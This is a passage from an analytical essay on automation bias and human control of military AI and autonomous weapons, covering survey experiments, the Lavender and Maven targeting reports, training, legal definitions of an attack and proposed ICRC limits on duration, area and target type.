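Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to view each aircraft and some of its features were hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random and described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants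 could keep or change their answer after receiving it.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the likelihood of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

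These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Even without time pressure, participants identified an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5. They therefore had good reason to listen to an adviser described as thoroughly tested.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They invited 529, and 236 completed it. They compared the 236 with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

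| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of the AI rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' better practice scores probably do not explain the whole gap. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. This is desirable in an operator, because it is more useful to know how reliable advice is than whether it came from a machine.

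The last row needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as evidence that people in both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of them, which gives about 1,580 rounds with advice in total. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A participant who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the 45% in the last row is very weak evidence of distrust.

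The cadet study is the closest of these experiments to the military question, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It suggests that people with military training can reject a machine's bad advice after seeing a target for only a few seconds. This gives some support to the flexible view that Horowitz helped develop. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they could not prove that training caused the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, during which many people became familiar with AI, and more than half of the invited cadets did not complete their survey.

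There are also reasons to expect worse results in combat. Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's label first. Participants' mistakes in the 12-minute survey had no consequences, and they had not been watching a screen all night. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gives no warning. The experimenters also made the advice wrong in about half of the rounds, but a system in service may be right for months. An earlier review that the paper cites found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate.

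But an experienced crew knows its own equipment far better than a cadet knows an imaginary algorithm. The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cited, which used a more realistic interface, was less encouraging. Other recent studies of American officers and cadets have mostly measured their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armies should use and supervise it. This is weaker evidence than the aircraft task, because people under pressure do not always do what they said they would in a survey.

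### Target recommendation in Gaza and Iran

There is less excuse for haste in choosing or approving targets from a list than in air defence, because there is usually no missile on its way. The best-known allegation of hasty approval comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 about Lavender, the system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and a check of a sample found it right about 90% of the time.

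The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law.

Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about decisions in seconds was probably wrong, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept under their rules of engagement.

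The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not seen records of how long analysts spent on each case. The military's answer describes what analysts were required to do, but some units may have done much less. Twenty seconds would be long enough for a conscious decision if an analyst had already studied the file, but the reports allege that analysts had not.

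If the allegation is accurate, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a marked person is a man does not make him more likely to be a fighter. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be marked wrongly, and checking their sex would identify only the women among them. The officer in this account made a decision, but had no information about the legal question of whether the target was a fighter.

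The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer would not clear the army either. If commanders accept weak evidence, a careful analyst can spend an hour on a file, follow the rules exactly and still approve a target without good reason to think the person is a fighter. The people who chose the standard would then be at fault. The paper warns that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

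During the American war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets, according to Bloomberg reporting that Kahn and colleagues cite. Senior commanders received information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, 20 people in an Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

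This shows how fast the process was but not how carefully anyone examined a target. Fewer people can do the same work either because software has taken over searching and copying, which leaves them free to think, or because they think less about each case. The school strike in Minab is also not known to have been approved by reflex, since officials blamed it on missing intelligence.

### Training and the design of displays

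Hawley's findings most directly suggest better training. He wanted crews to practise on difficult, unfamiliar cases and to learn when to trust the system. The Army has since included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still left these jobs before they became really proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

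In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) tested a desktop program that gives new crew members the kind of problems experts face. Soldiers who used it reported significant improvement in 6 of 11 areas of understanding and skill, but these self-ratings do not establish that they would have held fire against the Tornado. Graves and colleagues also found that the program could teach such decisions with invented scenarios and unclassified data, which makes this practice cheaper to provide.

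A better display would help when the operator has the right data in the wrong form. An indicator of climb and descent might have prevented the mistake on the Vincennes, and a warning that returning a launcher to ready would make it fire might have saved the F/A-18. Both suggestions benefit from hindsight, although Jaffe asked for the indicator before the accident, and Hawley had criticised Patriot's automatic mode in general because it gave operators so few chances to influence an engagement.

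Some displays also require people to think before they can approve something, which designers call cognitive forcing. For example, an operator might have to confirm from another source that no civilians are nearby before the approval button works. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make users think critically about a machine's output and check it independently. The machine's explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Most of this research is about civilian work, and soldiers under pressure could learn to click through an extra box as quickly as other users do.

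### More time, more people and earlier judgment

The Tornado case is the best evidence for a minimum time, since the board thought a delay would probably have corrected the label. But a crew cannot wait when several fast missiles are approaching its ship. A fixed minimum suits planned strikes and target lists better. Reviewing 37,000 people for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 days for 20 analysts working eight hours a day.

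Setting a minimum time for a decision does not ensure that people use it to think. Horowitz and Kahn's experiments do not show how much a minimum time would help, because their measure of difficulty combined shorter times with more hidden features. People were about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, but either the shorter times or the hidden features could have caused this.

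A second reviewer can catch a mistake if that person forms an independent opinion. In the cadet study, advice from a human analyst changed people's answers about as often as advice from an AI, so a reviewer who first sees a colleague's approval may accept it. Several people on the Vincennes wrongly reported that the airliner was descending, and their agreement made the report seem better supported. It would be safer to show the reviewer the evidence without the first verdict, and to use a different source where there is one. After the F/A-18 accident, the American military required the Air Force to authorise each Patriot shot. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, so the absence of further friendly-fire shootdowns doesn't show whether the rule worked. Hawley pointed out that the new rule was often too slow for ballistic missiles and had effectively taken Patriot out of the war.

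People can also exercise more of their judgment in advance, since control begins with design and planning, as Roff and Moyes argued. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that designers and commanders often have more control than the operator, who may be tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine. In its account, the operator's role is to guide the weapon, observe it, and stop it if it goes wrong.

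The Tornado case supports this argument. The most effective time to prevent the accident was before the war, when someone could have narrowed the criteria to missiles that Iraq had, or routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. In the F/A-18 case, keeping the launchers on standby was also an advance precaution, but it failed because the person who had to apply it at the critical moment misunderstood it. Advance judgment therefore reduces what an operator has to decide in a few seconds, but the operator still has to understand the decisions that remain.

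### "Mindful" control

The proposal to replace "meaningful" with "mindful" human control is meant to describe the state of mind that these remedies are supposed to produce. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argued that an army can have a responsible chain of command and an off switch that nobody intends to touch. He wanted the user to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to notice when tiredness, emotion or bias is affecting a decision. He also mentioned a similar proposal, "meaningful human deliberation", from Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute.

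The word's one advantage is that it applies to what the person is doing, not to the equipment. The F/A-18 director had every means of control but was not attending to what the order would do. However, Holland Michel called mindfulness a measurable standard without providing a measure, and critics could find it as vague as "meaningful". He also wrote that nobody can rush a mindful act. If that is true, the soldier entering a room cannot act mindfully, and the standard excludes decisions that Horowitz and Scharre meant to include. If mindfulness only means paying attention, a quick decision can meet the standard.

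He accepted that it may be too late to change the phrase, and suggested that investigators could use mindfulness as a standard after an incident. They would ask whether the user was attentive and whether the user trusted or dismissed the AI uncritically. Those are the right questions, but an officer under investigation has an obvious reason to claim that he was paying attention.

### Telling a decision from a reflex

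Nobody can observe attention directly, so an investigator or inspector has to look at how a person's decisions change with the evidence. Speed alone is a poor sign of attention. A well-trained pilot may judge a familiar situation correctly in two seconds and would still act differently if the radar data were different. A bored analyst may stare at a file for ten minutes without reading it, then approve it whatever it contains.

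The most direct test is to plant false recommendations among the real ones during exercises and count how many the operator rejects. The exercise has to be realistic, because a crew that knows a test has started will be unusually alert. American auditors found that crews in early Aegis tests could tell from various clues when a threat was coming and from which direction. Inspectors should also plant correct recommendations that look odd, because an operator could catch the false ones by rejecting everything strange without paying attention to whether it is correct.

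Records from real operations can show some cases where operators approve recommendations by reflex. Suppose operators rejected only 10 of 1,000 recommendations, and later checks show that 50 were wrong. The operators must have approved at least 40 of the wrong ones, even if all 10 rejections were correct. Without a separate estimate of the error rate, though, a 99% approval rate proves little, because the system may be very accurate.

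Several other signs are useful together:

- The operator looks at different information in different cases, and spends longer on ambiguous ones.
- Approval becomes less frequent when the operator learns that the system is unreliable in the current weather or terrain, as the cadets became more reluctant to follow an adviser that was still in testing.
- Before knowing the result, the operator can explain why the system picked this target and what evidence would have led to a refusal.
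- People in the unit have refused recommendations, and their commanders have not punished them for it.

A person can satisfy any one of these by habit or pretence. For example, an operator might memorise a standard explanation, so inspectors should compare the explanation with the data that were on the screen.

For an automatic defence, inspectors would apply the same tests to the orders that people give, such as switching the system on or changing its mode. Before a shift, they could ask the crew what will happen if a launcher returns to ready while the battery is in automatic mode. A director who does not know cannot make an informed decision about ordering that mode, however much time there is.

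## Which decision counts, and how long its information stays good

Testing whether a decision was informed requires knowing which decision to test. Horowitz and Scharre noted that commanders exercise control over the use of force both when they set the rules of engagement and when they order a particular attack. The people who design a weapon affect control in another way, because they determine whether anyone can use it lawfully at all. Horowitz and Scharre thought it was important which level of decision to test and asked how the choice would affect accountability, moral responsibility and controllability, but they did not choose one.

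### From the drawing board to the target

A person might exercise control at two further points, when activating the weapon and when approving each target. People know very different things at these five points.

| Decision | What the person can know | What the person cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | How the sensors and software work, and how often they failed in tests | Where and against whom anyone will use the weapon, and who will be nearby |
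| Rules of engagement | The aims of the campaign and the general risk to civilians | The facts of any particular attack |
| Order to attack | Intelligence about one area, the value of the target and the civilian harm to expect | What will change before the strike |
| Activation | The latest picture of the area, and the weapon's settings | Which object an autonomous weapon will hit, and exactly when and where |
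| Approval of each target | What the sensors show of this object at this moment | Anything the sensors miss, and often the intelligence behind the target |

Nobody has to approve an autonomous weapon's individual targets, so activation is the last decision a person must make about it, although a supervisor may step in later. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) described the result as a distance in time, space and understanding between the decision to use force and its consequences.

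The last person to decide isn't the best informed in every respect. An engineer knows the error rates better than the lieutenant at the launcher, and the commander who ordered the attack has a better idea of what destroying the target is worth. A person who approves single targets has the most recent picture, but the display can sway their judgment. Lena Trabucco suggested in her Modern War Institute essay that an operator might respond differently to a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it is not.

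It can also be unclear who chose the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Asia Times. Someone had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, but on the approach an AI system picked the precise target, probably propane tanks. So a person chose the site and is answerable for attacking it. But a hit on a propane tank can kill people who would survive a hit on the roof. Whoever sent the drone could estimate the civilian harm only by assuming that it would hit the worst possible point.

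### Where one attack ends

Article 36 required meaningful control over each individual attack. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each require "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects".

Assessing control at the level of the attack puts it where most of the legal duties apply, since the law of war frames distinction, proportionality and many precautions as rules about attacks. A general who writes rules of engagement for a whole war cannot weigh the danger that a particular attack poses to one row of houses.

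It is hard to say where one attack ends and the next begins. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but this definition doesn't include a way to count them. Suppose one autonomous weapon destroys six tanks in a column within a minute, and another destroys six tanks one by one across a province over two days. Article 36 would probably call the first a single attack and the second several, but its rule doesn't set a boundary between one attack and several.

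Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. One view that Boulanin and colleagues discuss is that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. No person makes a decision at that moment, so nobody would be applying the law as the attack began. Boulanin and colleagues instead date the attack from activation. From then on, any object in the area that matches the target description is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not found it yet. They took this idea from a 1982 survey about mines, in which members of a society for military law generally felt that a mine amounts to an attack once it directly endangers someone.

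The ICRC also treats an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, but it seems to count attacks differently from Article 36. It counts a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, so both weapons in the example would carry out six attacks, all beginning at activation. Whoever activates either weapon must be satisfied beforehand that every strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever in the area it happens.

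Counting this way makes it harder to excuse a bad strike by calling two days of searching a single attack. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that an attacker should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together. If a force launches loitering weapons against several radars as part of an air attack on an enemy's air defences, it may consider the value of the whole operation when assessing each strike. But the ICRC insists that even such an attack is a finite event with defined limits, and that unrelated strikes each need their own assessment. Otherwise a commander could use the importance of the campaign to justify a nearly worthless strike.

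Article 36's rule works better as a test of the commander's judgment than as a way of counting attacks. One decision can cover all six tanks in the column because the same facts apply to each. For one decision to cover tanks scattered across a province, the commander must know enough about every place where the weapon might find one.

### Control spread over the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof thought it was a mistake to look for one decisive moment. Her blog post in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) came from research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. The post follows an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

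Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the civilian damage, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already checked and approved the target. The pilot flies to the zone from which the bomb can reach the compound, a computer suggests the best time to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates using satellite signals. The pilot does not see the compound, gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. If a target comes up during a flight, the pilot may not know what kind of target it is.

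This resembles pressing a button when a light comes on. Ekelhof pointed out that one could argue the opposite, because the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. But she thought the better question was whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. Some people set the objectives, while others approve targets, estimate damage or choose weapons. Those who approve a target often do so before anyone has considered which weapon to use.

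Trabucco made a similar point with an imaginary Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone asks for permission to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and the drone fires with one second left, killing six civilians. An inquiry that looked only at the operator would miss the earlier decisions of the designer, who built a weapon that could fire without an answer, and the campaign planner, who authorised it to strike in remote areas.

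Ekelhof is right about where much of the judgment happens in a planned strike, but her F-16 case is about a building that people chose, so somebody in the organisation could know each important fact about it. When an autonomous weapon searches for its own target, nobody knows at launch which object it will strike or what will be beside it, and dividing control among more people does not provide that information.

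### Decisions made in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asked whether people could authorise an autonomous system's actions well before it acts. Her model was the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Under an "advance control directive", people with command authority would consult experts and choose what the system may do, without time pressure. They would be responsible for the actions they authorised.

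Devitt considered three situations in which a person watching in real time may not be much use. A system may act too fast for anyone to follow, too many systems may act at once, or so little may happen for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. She proposed using simulation to bring these operations to human speed. In a simulation, people could slow a fast countermeasure enough to discuss each step, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that its rare events came close together.

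The medical analogy is imperfect because patients decide what happens to their own bodies, while commanders would decide what happens to other people. A doctor reading the directive at the bedside can also see whether the patient's condition is the one it was written for, but nobody makes that check for a weapon that is out of contact.

The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because people must still do everything feasible to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Devitt did not specify legal requirements or operational limits, and she left open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

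Advance directives are probably best suited to fast defensive systems, because an incoming missile tonight will look much like the one the planners had in mind this morning. A slow system would need a directive with an expiry time and a list of events that bring a person back into the decision. Devitt's peaceful example is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that crosses the ocean by itself but switches to remote operation when it has to avoid a collision.

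### A radar hunter from launch to strike

A loitering munition such as the Harpy, which can search for radars for hours, shows why an expiry time matters. The following flight is hypothetical.

At two in the afternoon, an officer wants to clear a path for an air raid planned for five o'clock. Intelligence indicates that three mobile radars are in a district of farmland and villages, and that their crews mostly keep them switched off. The officer gives the weapon a description of the radars' signals, a search area and a time limit of three hours. Images from that morning show no civilians near any of the radars. Based on what the officer knows, a strike on any of them would be lawful, and the officer launches the weapon.

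For the first two hours, the weapon circles and detects nothing. At 3:00, one crew drives its radar into the yard of a village clinic. At 3:30, the soldiers at another site surrender to advancing infantry, who guard them beside the captured radar. At 4:00, headquarters cancels the air raid. At 4:20, a radar switches on, and the weapon detects a matching signal and dives.

If this is the radar in the clinic yard, it is still a military target, but the officer's estimate of civilian harm is badly wrong. If the infantry have switched on the captured radar to see whether it works, the strike may kill their own soldiers and prisoners whom the law protects, and destroying the radar no longer offers any military advantage. Even destroying the radar in the empty field is worth less than it was at two o'clock, because there is no longer a raid to protect. A weapon that only matches signals will attack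 in all three cases, because the signal is the same.

Some of the officer's information therefore went out of date sooner than the rest. The object was still a military radar, but its surroundings and the value of destroying it had changed within two hours.

A surrender can change the legal status of a human target within seconds, and sensors may not recognise it. The ICRC points out that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look the same in sensor data as one about to shoulder it. Even governments disagree about some signals. The United States and Canada treat a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender.

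The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Using swarms of these weapons that could not recognise defenceless soldiers might also violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

### How quickly a check becomes out of date

A calculation, again only an illustration, shows how quickly information about an area can go out of date. Suppose an officer checks an area and finds no civilian vehicles. Vehicles then enter at random, on average two an hour. The chance that at least one enters within t hours of the check is 1 − e^(−2t).

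| Time since the last check | Chance that at least one civilian vehicle has entered |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 15% |
| 21 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 3 hours | 99.8% |

HARM, the American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and the chance that a civilian vehicle arrives in that time is 14%. Over the Harpy's 2.7 hours, the chance is 99.5%. Someone who fires a HARM can still give some weight to the last look at the area, but someone who launches a Harpy has to assume that civilian vehicles will arrive during the search.

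The figures don't give the chance of killing anyone, because a vehicle may enter and leave without coming near a target. Real traffic comes in bunches, especially when people are fleeing. With the same average of two vehicles an hour, bunching makes it less likely that any vehicle has entered, but more likely that there are many at once.

The rate at which civilians arrive matters as much as the time elapsed. If one civilian vessel enters a stretch of open sea every two days on average, the chance that one will enter within three hours is only 6%. A three-hour search could therefore be reasonable there but reckless over farmland, where civilians arrive more often.

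### Limits that keep the decision informed

The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues propose several limits on autonomous weapons, most of which make it more likely that what a person knew when activating the weapon will still be true when it strikes.

- **Type of target.** The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature. Their legal status rarely changes, and they are also easier to recognise. A weapon that matches the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.
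- **Duration.** A time limit sets a maximum age for the information behind the decision.
- **Area.** A person can examine a small area more thoroughly, and less can enter it. If a quarter of the area gets a quarter of the traffic in the example, the chance of an arrival takes 20 minutes to reach 15%, instead of five. After three hours it is still 78%, so a small area doesn't remove the need for a time limit.
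- **Number of strikes.** A weapon that must stop after two strikes returns the decision to a person, who can look at what happened. If each strike has an independent 5% chance of hitting something civilian, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with two strikes and 40% with ten. If the target description itself is wrong, the limit caps the number of wrong strikes.
- **Situation.** Keeping these weapons to places without civilians, or using barriers to keep civilians out, slows down the most dangerous kind of change.
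- **Supervision.** A person who watches the weapon can notice a change and stop it. Where this isn't feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself.

Several of these limits have precedents. In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. The treaty that bans cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to find and hit a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

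Boulanin and colleagues wanted people to combine the measures, so that tighter limits or closer supervision would make up for a less predictable environment. They did not propose figures for time or area. They doubted that restrictions on the weapon alone would be enough in most modern fighting, and thought a person would have to supervise it except in the most static and predictable conditions. By this standard, the officer with the radar hunter needed a much shorter search or a way to call the weapon off when the radar moved to the clinic.

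In August 2026, shortly before the GGE's last session, the ICRC submitted a working paper in which it asked governments to restore the restriction to objects that are military by nature. It also proposed banning weapons whose target description represents people and weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is how the antipersonnel mine treaty describes mines.

The ICRC supported the ban partly because security forces might use these weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and because armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

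The working paper did not propose adding a rule to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, but the ICRC had not given up the idea. Its advocacy paper from the same month, ICRC (2026), still called for limits on the "situations" in which armed forces use these weapons.

### Military objections

The proposed limits mostly don't require a person to approve each target. A weapon can react as fast as its designers can make it within an area and a period that a person has chosen. Trabucco argued in the Modern War Institute essay that requiring a person to authorise every engagement would cancel the advantage of a machine that may be faster and make fewer mistakes. This is a common objection to human approval, and a strong one when each target must be approved.

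Horowitz and Scharre's objection to requiring an abort option also applies to supervision. An enemy can jam the radio link to a loitering munition, and a signal may reveal where its operators are. The ICRC largely accounts for this by requiring supervision and intervention only as far as they are feasible. A self-destruct timer works without a radio link.

Time limits also have a military disadvantage. A radar crew that knows a weapon will search for only twenty minutes can leave its radar off and wait. That may be acceptable to an attacker who only wants the radar off during a raid. To keep the radar off all afternoon, the attacker would have to send a series of weapons and check the area again before each launch, which is safer for civilians but more expensive.

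The restriction to objects that are military by nature excludes many things that armies have good reason to attack, such as a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross or a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. It could even encourage an enemy to move its supplies in civilian lorries. A commander could still attack these targets with a weapon that a person aims. The restriction would be most limiting where jamming prevents a person from choosing the target, but there the jamming would also prevent anyone from updating the weapon if the lorry were now carrying refugees.

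Missile defence is a problem for the ICRC's rule about places without civilians. A system that protects a city from rockets operates above many thousands of civilians, and debris can fall on them. Read literally, the rule would forbid the system's automatic mode, even though switching that mode off might kill far more people. The rule is more plausible if it refers to the airspace where the system looks for targets. The crew would then have to know that no airliners were there.

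Ekelhof warned that new rules based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces select targets could weaken existing law. An example would be a rule that required the F-16 pilot to repeat the whole legal analysis in the cockpit. Limits on duration or area avoid this problem because they apply whether a planner, a commander or an operator sets them.

Boulanin and colleagues contrast experts who expect better technology to make strict limits unnecessary with others who think the law requires human judgment however good the weapon is. In practice, both groups accept controls on the weapon's settings and environment, and some form of interaction between person and machine.

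Better sensors could keep some of the officer's information up to date. A radar hunter could break off its dive whenever its camera detected a vehicle or a building near the radar, which would require no judgment of proportionality. But it would also call off some lawful attacks, since an attack can be lawful even if it puts a few civilians at risk. Before those attacks could go ahead, someone would have to judge how much civilian harm destroying this particular radar would justify, and the officer who launched the weapon at two o'clock could not do that without knowing about the clinic.
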